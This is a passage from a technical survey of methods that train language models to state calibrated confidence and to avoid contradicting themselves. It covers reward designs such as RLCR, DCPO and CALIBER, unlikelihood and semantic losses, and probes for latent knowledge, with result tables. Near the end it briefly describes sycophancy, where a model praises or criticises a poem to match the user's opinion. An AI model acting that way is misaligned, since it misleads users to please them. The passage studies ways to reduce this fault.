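The main experiments trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses, here 32, and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The training set held 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The researchers had removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so that some questions were much more uncertain than others.

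The model trained with the plain reward never stated a confidence during training, so the researchers asked it for one after it answered. They also trained a classifier, the same size as that model, to predict whether the model's answer is right. The other tasks are six datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
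|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Plain reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Plain reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Its Brier score there is less impressive. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would score 0.235, so distinguishing doubtful answers from the rest improved the score by only about 0.025. On the other tasks, RLCR beat the classifier mainly in ranking right answers above wrong ones, and its ECE of 0.21 is still poor.

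Averages over several datasets can also hide cases where a model looks well calibrated by accident. The plain-reward model states a confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question, so it looks well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the models are right about 90% of the time.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Adding the analysis to the plain-reward model lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The size of the effect depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after training with the plain reward and 0.23 after RLCR.

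In a second set of experiments, on mathematics, the model's analyses of its uncertainty were generic, so the researchers tried a supervised warm-up on 500 examples with analyses written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. Calibration improved, but accuracy on non-mathematical tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model.

When they read the model's responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned from mathematics, not from the model forgetting what it knew, as they had first suspected. They could not have learned this from a benchmark score alone.

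### Conflicting gradients

Ma and colleagues argue that in any reward that combines accuracy and calibration, the two objectives conflict when the model is overconfident. Their proof covers one question and all the model's possible responses, each with its own confidence level. The accuracy objective is the average correctness of the responses, and the calibration objective penalizes the difference between average confidence and average accuracy.

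The proof assumes that average confidence exceeds accuracy, and that confidence and correctness are positively correlated across the responses. An update can then lower average confidence by moving probability from confident responses to doubtful ones. Doubtful responses are more often wrong, so the same update lowers accuracy. Formally, the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they point in opposing directions, equals

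−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(correctness, confidence)

where ℓ is the calibration loss and c the average confidence. The derivative is positive for an overconfident model and the covariance is positive by assumption.

For example, suppose a model gives a right response with 90% confidence half the time, and a wrong response with 70% confidence the other half. Average confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%. Moving ten points of probability from the right response to the wrong one lowers average confidence to 78%, which the calibration gradient favours, but it also lowers accuracy to 40%.

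In this example, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 30 points to 38. The proof does not account for this because it treats accuracy as a fixed target when computing the calibration gradient. If the gradient includes the change in accuracy and the loss is the squared gap, the inner product becomes proportional to Var(correctness) − Cov(correctness, confidence). This is never negative when confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the conflict disappears. The theorem holds for training that keeps the target fixed, but it does not show that accuracy and calibration conflict in general.

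The theorem is also compatible with the one about RLCR. Damani and colleagues show that if a model can choose any answer and attach any confidence to it, the best choice is both accurate and calibrated. Ma and colleagues describe the direction of one update from an overconfident starting point, where the same parameters control the answers and the confidences. Two objectives with the same optimum can still produce different updates from the same starting point, so training that stops early or takes a poor route may lose accuracy that the optimum would have kept.

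RLCR's reward scores each response separately, so it is also not the objective in the proof. In the example, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for the right response and 0.49 for the wrong one, so it favours the right response, as the correctness reward does.

RLCR has a credit assignment problem because GRPO applies the same number to every token of a response. Suppose a group contains two right answers, with confidences of 20% and 90%, and two wrong ones, with confidences of 10% and 90%. Their rewards are 0.36, 0.99, −0.01 and −0.81, averaging 0.13. The wrong answer with 10% confidence is below the average, so the update makes that confidence less likely even though it was well judged. The right answer with 20% confidence is above the average, so the update makes that poor estimate more likely. Over many samples, the effect of correctness on the confidence tokens cancels out, as a baseline's would,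 but until then it adds noise.

Ma and colleagues propose decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), which removes this noise by splitting the reward. The reasoning and answer tokens receive only the correctness reward. The reward for the confidence tokens is the negative of the distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of the group's responses that were right. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 87.5% for each right response and 37.5% for each wrong one.

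The reward is not a proper score because it uses the distance itself rather than its square. If the model can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones on this question, stating 87.5% confidence gives the highest expected reward, although only 75% of the responses are right. The paper's optimality theorem assumes a proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward used in the experiments.

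Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table shows averages over five mathematical benchmarks when the model states its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Plain reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The paper's headline result, a fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, compares DCPO with the untrained model. RLCR had already achieved almost all of that fall, and DCPO's advantage over RLCR is mainly 4.3 points of accuracy. Much of that advantage comes from the two AIME exams, which have only 30 problems each. On AIME 2024, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with the plain reward, a difference of about two problems.

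The last row is better evidence for separate rewards, because it changes only that feature. But the combined version had a much higher ECE than RLCR, which also combines its rewards. DCPO's confidence reward may work badly in combination, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about other combined rewards.

An independent comparison did not reproduce the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with both methods on problems from the same collection, but with longer responses and a different version of the algorithm. On eight mathematical benchmarks, accuracy was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with the plain reward. On eight other datasets, all three were within 0.2 points of each other. Any conflict between accuracy and calibration therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

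### Starting from narrow confidence

Splitting the reward does not help with confidence values that the model never states. Before training, the models that Wang and colleagues sampled rarely stated a confidence below 0.5. During RLCR training, the eight responses to a question contained, on average, about five or fewer different confidence values.

A model in this position can still lower its average error by moving between the few values it uses. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with RLCR, DCPO and a third method. During training, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models became less overconfident on average without getting better at recognising their errors.

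The trained RLCR model nevertheless had a higher AUROC on the mathematical benchmarks than the untrained model (0.82 against 0.72), which seems to contradict the training curves. One possible explanation is that training kept only questions that received both right and wrong responses. If the curves come from those questions, they leave out the ones the model always got right or always got wrong, which are the easiest to tell apart.

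The trained model's confidence still adjusted too little to difficulty. Between MATH-500 and the harder MinervaMath, RLCR's accuracy dropped by 39.1 percentage points, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7. Confidence that varies too little raises the Brier score. If a model is right half the time on some kind of question but never states less than 90%, its expected Brier score on those questions is at least (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 higher than necessary.

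Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each of about 37,000 questions and replaced the confidence stated in each response with a target. The target is the average of the response's correctness (100% or 0%) and the success rate on that question. If the success rate is 80%, a right response gets 90% and a wrong one gets 40%. The targets for that question average 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, so they are calibrated for the question as a whole and still give right responses higher confidence than wrong ones.

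Of the targets, 61% were exactly 0% or 100%, because the model solved many questions either always or never. Wang and colleagues therefore drew 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The balanced set no longer matches the true frequencies, but it covers the whole scale. The model learns to state its confidence from every response, but it learns the reasoning only from correct ones. This avoids the mistake in Cacioli's preregistered run, where filtering out wrong answers also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence.

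| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
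| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study, without lowering average accuracy. The two stages seem to have different effects. On tasks other than mathematics, CalibSFT alone lowered ECE but worsened the ranking of answers compared with the untrained model, and reinforcement learning then improved the ranking.

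CalibSFT alone also made the model underconfident on easy problems. On grade-school mathematics, it was 94.6% accurate but had an ECE of 0.31. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.054 of that, because confidence can't exceed 100%. Training with RLCR afterwards reduced the ECE to 0.03.

The runs with CalibSFT had an extra training stage and used information from 1.8 million sampled responses, so part of their advantage could come from more training. More training is a less likely explanation for their higher AUROC, because AUROC was falling during ordinary RLCR training.

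### Confidence before and after reasoning

DCPO and CalibSFT both average the model's success rate on the question with the correctness of one response to form a single target. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two quantities separate by asking the model for two confidences. The model states the first after reading the question but before reasoning, and training compares it with the share of sampled responses that were correct. The model states the second after answering, and training compares it with the correctness of that answer. Both comparisons use squared error, so each reward is proper for the information available when the model states that confidence.

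The first confidence is hard to train with GRPO. All responses to a question have the same target, so if they all state the same number, they earn the same reward and the comparison within the group gives no training signal. Finlay and colleagues found that the first confidence collapsed to a few values when they trained everything at once, so they trained it alone at the start, for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

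On mathematics, the domain used for training, CALIBER's second confidence had an ECE of 0.028 with the smaller model, compared with 0.092 for RLCR. With the larger model, the figures were 0.022 and 0.029. The researchers used the same test questions to choose which checkpoint of each model to report, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. Another method in the comparison had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, which is what a nearly constant confidence would produce.

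To test whether the match between position and target matters, they swapped the two targets. With the smaller model, this made almost no difference on mathematics (an ECE of 0.024). The swapped version had a higher ECE on all three new datasets with both model sizes. On the science exam GPQA, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.143 with the targets swapped, against 0.025 without. The swapped models also had a different first stage of training, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

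### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, also ask for two confidences, but one concerns the reasoning and the other the answer. They start from RLCR's reward and subtract another penalty. If r is the stated confidence in the reasoning, the penalty is

λ₁(q − r)² for a right answer, and λ₂r² for a wrong one.

A right answer therefore gets the most reward when both confidences are high, and a wrong answer gets the most when both are low. No one checks the reasoning, so r is trained only on whether the answer was right.

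The extra penalty shifts the best stated confidence. If both weights equal λ and the model knows only that its answer has a chance p of being right, its best choice for r is p·q, and its best choice for q is

q = p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

which is lower than p unless p is 0 or 1. With λ = 0.2 and even odds, the model does best by stating about 48%. The reward is therefore no longer quite proper. It leans towards doubt, which helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions.

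The ablations fit this reading. Lee and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on six other datasets, where RLCR had an ECE of 0.20. Nearly all of the improvement came from the penalty on wrong answers, which pushes confidence down. With that penalty alone, ECE fell to 0.15 and AUROC was 0.53, about the same as RLCR's 0.54. With only the penalty on right answers, ECE was 0.21.

### Results on new tasks

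CalibSFT, CALIBER and RL-ARC all aim to improve calibration outside the training domain. The models in the table were all trained on mathematics, and the figures are averages over datasets from other fields. Each cell gives the results for the plain reward, RLCR and the newer method, in that order. The datasets differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Newer method and model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
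|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT before RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 43.9 / 44.0 / 45.7 | 0.52 / 0.31 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.69 / 0.71 |
| CALIBER, 7 billion parameters | 36.0 / 35.7 / 35.4 | 0.57 / 0.29 / 0.16 | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
| CALIBER, 30 billion parameters | 40.8 / 34.6 / 40.0 | 0.59 / 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.70 / 0.75 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 / 46.0 / 47.3 | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.54 / 0.54 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 51.0 / 51.6 | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.66 / 0.69 |

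RLCR lowered ECE by 40% to 60% in every row, and the newer methods lowered it further. Accuracy was mostly within two points of the plain reward's, or higher. The main exception was the 30-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.8% on GPQA when trained with RLCR, compared with 59.9% with the plain reward and 58.0% with CALIBER. Finlay and colleagues do not explain the drop, and it did not occur with their smaller model.

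The newer methods improved AUROC much less than ECE. Their additional benefit on new tasks therefore seems to come largely from lowering confidence overall, which is useful when a model trained on mathematics is given harder questions from other fields but doesn't help much in deciding which answers to check. RL-ARC's Brier score with Qwen2.5-7B was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%. On GPQA, CALIBER's smaller model scored 0.246, also worse than the 0.236 it would have got by always stating 38%, its accuracy.

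Very hard questions remain a problem for all of these rewards. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the models that Finlay and colleagues trained were right about 5% of the time. With CALIBER, the smaller model's ECE was 0.30 and the larger model's was 0.40, so both still stated confidences far above their accuracy. The training problems came from a set that another language model solved up to 70% of the time, and they included few questions that models almost always get wrong.

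## Contradiction penalties from labelled pairs and logical rules

Calibration losses and rewards score one answer at a time, but a contradiction penalty has to compare statements. If people or rules determine before training which statements conflict, the wording is fixed and only the model's probabilities for the statements vary. The penalty is then a differentiable function of those probabilities, with no sampling step or outside judge to block the gradient.

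### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training adds a term to cross-entropy that lowers the probability of text the model should not write. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced the term to stop models from repeating themselves, and *Don’t Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, from the same year, applied it to contradictions. For a contradictory reply with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

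L_UL = − Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | context and earlier tokens))

The penalty is 2.30 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01. The full objective is cross-entropy on acceptable replies plus α times this penalty.

The examples came from Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled "entailing", "neutral" or "contradiction". The second sentence of each pair served as a reply to the first. Training applied the unlikelihood loss to about 110,000 contradictory pairs and cross-entropy to the others. The table shows perplexity, which is lower for replies to which the model assigns higher probability, and how often the model ranked an acceptable reply above a contradictory one.

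| Type of reply | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Preferred before | Preferred after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Entailing, matched only by annotation | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 | | |

The original model often favoured contradictions, probably because they repeat many words of the sentence they contradict. The trained model took the context into account. When a speaker had said they did not like running, training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 and lowered that of "I despise running" from 29.9 to 9.4. When the speaker had said they liked running, training had the opposite effect. But the original model had not trained on Dialogue NLI, so the improvement reflects new data as well as a new loss.

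The loss also made some good replies less likely, as the second row shows, probably in part because it penalizes every token of a bad reply. Suppose the model gives "I", "love" and "running" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 in a contradictory reply. The penalties are 2.30, 0.51 and 1.61, so the two harmless words, "I" and "love", account for most of the loss. Cross-entropy on good replies raises the probability of words they share with bad ones. If "I" opens both the good and the bad reply to the same sentence and α is 1, the two terms balance when "I" has a probability of 0.5.

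*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) treats such losses as logical formulas about token predictions. Read this way, the unlikelihood loss requires that none of the reply's tokens appear. Avoiding the contradiction only requires that they do not all appear together, which would give a loss of −log(1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.34. The gradient of this loss is six times as large for the logit of "love" as for the logit of "I". But the product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly with length. For twenty tokens at a perplexity of 12.5, it is about 10⁻²², which leaves almost no gradient. Penalizing each token separately avoids this problem but also penalizes the harmless words.

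The side effect did not appear in a second test with full conversations, where the perplexity of entailing replies fell from 23.3 to 21.5. The intended effect was also smaller in that test, with the perplexity of contradictory replies rising from 35.9 to 63.5.

Unlikelihood training also does not specify which tokens gain the probability that a bad token loses. Suppose the speaker dislikes running, and after "I" the model gives "love" 60%, "like" 30% and "despise" 10%. One gradient step of size 1 against "love" lowers it to 36%, but raises "like" to 51% and "despise" only to 13%. Most of the probability that "love" lost has gone to "like", which also contradicts the speaker's dislike of running. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) makes the related objection that the loss can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens.

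*The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compares each bad token with an alternative sampled from the model's own most likely tokens. If s⁻ and s⁺ are the logits of the bad token and the alternative, the loss is log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺)). This keeps rare tokens from gaining probability, and with repeated rounds of training it gave the best overall results on three tasks, including avoiding contradictions. However, the method assumes that the model's other likely tokens are acceptable, and in the example it would pick "like" three times out of four.

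*Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) instead uses DPO to compare whole responses. When a problem's premises contradict each other, the preferred response stops, while the rejected one keeps drawing conclusions.

### Semantic loss

A general rule can cover many pairs of statements that nobody has labelled. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) turns a rule into a loss by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari applied this method to language models in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024). They measured the probability of a statement as the probability of one answer token, such as "yes" in reply to "Is a daffodil a flower?"

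Take the rule "A implies B", where A is "a daffodil is a flower" and B is "a daffodil is mortal". Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.3. The rule fails only if A is true and B is false, so the probability that it holds is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.37

and the loss is −log 0.37 = 0.994. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two answers are independent.

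The gradient is +0.17 for the logit of A and −0.51 for the logit of B. Gradient descent raises the probability of B, but it also lowers the probability of A, because the rule can be satisfied either by rejecting the premise or by accepting the conclusion. In general, the gradient on B is p(B) / (1 − p(A)) times as large as the gradient on A, so the premise moves more than the conclusion whenever the two probabilities add up to less than one.

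The table shows two cases in which both statements are true and the initial loss is 0.994. We assume that training adjusts only these two logits, in small steps, until the rule holds with 95% probability.

| Starting probabilities | Final probability of A | Final probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.9, B 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| A 0.7, B 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

In the second case, the model becomes consistent by rejecting a true premise it had accepted, and it still rejects the true conclusion. The loss cannot capture this error.

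Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that the loss can hinder factuality, and add the known premise to the rule. The requirement becomes "A, and A implies B", which holds only if both statements are true. Its loss is −log(0.9 × 0.3) = 1.31, and gradient descent raises both probabilities. This is cross-entropy on two true statements, with the rule supplying the label for the second. This fix works only when someone already knows whether A is true.

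The version with the known premise also gives a stronger training signal by one measure. Richardson and colleagues call a rule more informative if fewer combinations of truth values satisfy it. Three of the four combinations satisfy "A implies B", which gives it 0.415 bits, while only one satisfies the version with the known premise, which gives it 2 bits. They suggest that replacing cross-entropy with weaker rules may not improve pretraining, though they did not train any models to test this.

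### Independence and overconfidence

The independence assumption can make a consistency penalty work against calibration. Suppose a model is uncertain whether an unfamiliar animal is a bird, and assigns 50% to both "it is a bird" and "it has feathers". These probabilities are compatible with the rule that birds have feathers, since both statements could be true half the time and both false the other half. But the semantic loss treats the statements as independent, which gives a probability of 0.75 that the rule holds and a penalty of 0.29. The loss reaches zero only if the model assigns 0% to "it is a bird" or 100% to "it has feathers".

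*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves this for rules in general. With independent probabilities, the loss reaches its minimum only when the model assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to enough statements to guarantee the rule. In the paper's example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once, and minimising the loss forces the network to assign a probability of 0 to one particular light being on.

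In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) reply that the bias comes from training only on cases that satisfy the rule. When they built the traffic light from images of handwritten digits and included cases labelled as violations of the rule, the bias did not appear. This is hard to do for general truths, because no flower breaks the rule that flowers are mortal. The LoCo-LM loss rewards only satisfied rules, and both sides agree that this kind of loss can cause the bias. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) also note that assuming independence can bias what the model learns.

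### The LoCo-LM experiments

The 2024 workshop paper tested the loss on Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The training data, from the BeliefBank collection, consisted of 2,224 rules and 1,072 statements about 7 entities, each statement labelled true or false. The test covered 12,636 statements about 85 entities. Because about 90% of the statements are false, the researchers measured factuality by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that a model cannot raise by answering "false" to everything. Consistency is the share of rules that the model's answers satisfy, counting only rules whose premise is true according to those answers.

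| Facts used in training | Loss | F1 on test facts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Only those that serve as premises | Cross-entropy | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Only those that serve as premises | Semantic | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Random 5% of all facts | Cross-entropy | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Random 5% of all facts | Semantic | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Random 10% of all facts | Cross-entropy | 0.91 | 0.90 |
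| Random 10% of all facts | Semantic | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Random 75% of all facts | Cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Random 75% of all facts | Semantic | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With premises alone, the semantic loss did far better than cross-entropy. It also beat ConCoRD, a method that leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers with an external logic solver (0.91 on both measures). But the semantic loss used rules that link the premises to their conclusions, and cross-entropy training did not. When cross-entropy training included 75% of the facts, the advantage disappeared. The rules therefore seem to help mainly by filling in missing labels.

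The second row also shows a weakness in the consistency score. That model labelled almost everything false yet scored 0.72, because the score excludes every rule whose premise the model labels false.

The 2025 paper reports results for Llama-2-7B trained on different kinds of rule. The last three columns of the table measure whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. The reverse of "A implies B" here is "not B implies not A", which is logically equivalent.

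| Training | Factuality (F1) | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| None, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| Cross-entropy on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation rules | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Implications with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

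Training on implications gave nearly perfect factuality and implication scores, but the model almost always gave the same answer to a statement and its negation. Training on negation alone lowered the implication score from 0.45 to 0.14. Training on one kind of rule evidently doesn't make a model consistent with the others, so a developer has to include each kind that matters. Training on both kinds gave the best balance, though with some loss of factuality. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same combination raised the factuality score from 0.45 to 0.73 and the negation score from 0.42 to 0.80.

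The cross-entropy baseline is hard to trust here. Its F1 fell below the untrained model's, to 0.21, after training on correct facts, which suggests the run went badly. The combined rules raised perplexity on ordinary text from 52.3 to 62.2, although Calanzone and colleagues conclude that fluency did not suffer.

Some of the gains carried over to new facts. After training on properties of six broad categories such as "dog" and "car", the model answered questions about 432 narrower categories. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and implication consistency from 0.63 to 0.80, but reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. On EntailmentBank, a set of multi-step arguments, the models trained on implications also broke fewer rules. Every statement in that test is labelled true, so a model that accepted everything would get a perfect score.

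### Tests on larger models

The largest model that Calanzone and colleagues trained with the loss had eight billion parameters. Tests of other models show that larger models still produce contradictions. Richardson and colleagues tested twelve pretrained models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The models satisfied this rule better than chance on only 16% to 23% of examples, and large models did little better than small ones.

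Larger models did worse on implications. The share of examples on which Gemma-3 models beat chance fell from 80% at 270 million parameters to 45% at 12 billion. The larger models tended to give the specific premise, "a golden retriever is a dog", more probability than the broader conclusion that it is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues warn against reading this as worse reasoning. People usually call a golden retriever a dog rather than a mammal, so token probabilities may partly reflect usage, even after rescaling to allow for competing words. A semantic loss on such probabilities could then penalize ordinary usage.

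More capable models still contradict themselves when the logical form of a question changes. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but their consistency across reworded versions was 86.6% and 60.3%. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before answering, its consistency rose to 85.4%. Changes to logical structure, such as double negation, lowered consistency more than a change from active to passive voice.

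Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, found that o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed 21% to 38% of their answers when the researchers rewrote the rules of a problem in equivalent forms, about 20 percentage points more than the variation between repeated runs. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt raised Gemini's accuracy by 2.7 points and lowered Qwen's by 0.8. The researchers reduced the inconsistency by giving the model an encoded diagram of the problem's logic, which is identical for equivalent versions, rather than by penalizing contradictions. Building the diagram requires a formal version of the problem.

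### A negation loss for a probe

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use negation for a different purpose. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), leaves the language model unchanged and trains a linear probe on its internal states, without any correct answers. The model reads each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The probe turns the two internal states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the respective answer is true, and training minimizes

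L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to one. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0 + 0.01. The second term alone would not be enough either, because it is zero when a probe outputs zero for both answers. Since the combined loss always favours certainty, the probe's output is not a calibrated probability, even if its yes-or-no answers are right.

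Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. A misleading prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS. The CCS loss separates answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, so the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

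Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, by outputting 1 and 0 for questions with the property and 0 and 1 for the rest. The proof does not show that training finds such a probe, so they also tested this.

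They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained 50 probes on the internal states of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to detect her opinion. Simpler methods that look for the most prominent difference between states behaved similarly, which suggests prominence matters more than the consistency term.

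*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) extended CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in models of up to nine billion parameters. Replacing "not" with a meaningless string worsened the scores of models that had separated the pairs well, so their internal states reflect negation. But harmfulness is itself a prominent feature, so a probe could separate these pairs without representing truth.

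### Beyond fixed statements

To use any of these losses, someone must specify in advance which statements to compare. Calanzone and colleagues compute the semantic loss from one answer token per statement, and Richardson and colleagues list longer spans and paraphrases of varying length as unsolved in their framework. In an open-ended essay, someone would first have to find the claims and turn them into questions. Labelling pairs also becomes impractical, since 1,000 claims form 499,500 pairs. Some contradictions involve no conflicting pair. For example, any two of the claims "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Carl is taller than Anna" can be true together, but all three cannot.

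Whether two statements conflict can depend on context. "I work as a nurse" and "I work as a teacher" may both be true of someone who has two jobs, or who said them in different years. A fixed label applies to every such pair regardless of context. Logical rules can also have exceptions. The workshop paper uses the rule "if it is a bird, it can fly" as an example. Combined with the known premise that penguins are birds, this rule would train a model to say that penguins fly.

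An automatic contradiction detector can label far more text than people can, and Adolphs and colleagues use a classifier in this way to label their model's own replies. But if contradictions are rare, a large share of the flagged replies can be false alarms. Suppose 2% of replies contradict something earlier, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It then correctly flags 1.8% of all replies and wrongly flags 4.9%, so nearly three quarters of the replies that unlikelihood training would make less likely do not contradict anything earlier.

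## Training a model to agree with itself across related prompts

Consistency training compares a model's answers to related prompts, so a developer can use it without listing the conflicting statements in advance. The semantic loss uses the probabilities of fixed statements, whereas consistency training usually compares text the model has written and therefore needs one of the methods for handling the sampling step, which can't be differentiated directly.

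### Scoring several answers together

Pres and colleagues argue that a loss or reward misses some faults if it scores each answer separately. If a model praises a poem to a user who likes it and criticizes it to one who doesn't, each reply may seem reasonable on its own, and only comparing them shows that the user's opinion changed the verdict.

They therefore propose a function φ that scores a group of prompts and answers. In its basic form, φ equals −1 if a relation R holds between the prompts but a relation S does not hold between the answers, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, R holds when two prompts ask the same question but reveal different user opinions, and S holds when the answers have the same meaning.

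The relations between prompts need to be chosen carefully. For factual consistency, Pres and colleagues propose that if two statements contradict each other, the model should judge one true and the other false. Taken literally, this rule would make the model accept one of two wrong dates for the same battle, when it should reject both.

The function can enter training in three ways:

- as a hard constraint: minimize L_main subject to E[φ] = 0
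- as a weighted penalty: minimize L_main − λ E[φ]
- as a projection: minimize L_main + min KL(q ‖ p)

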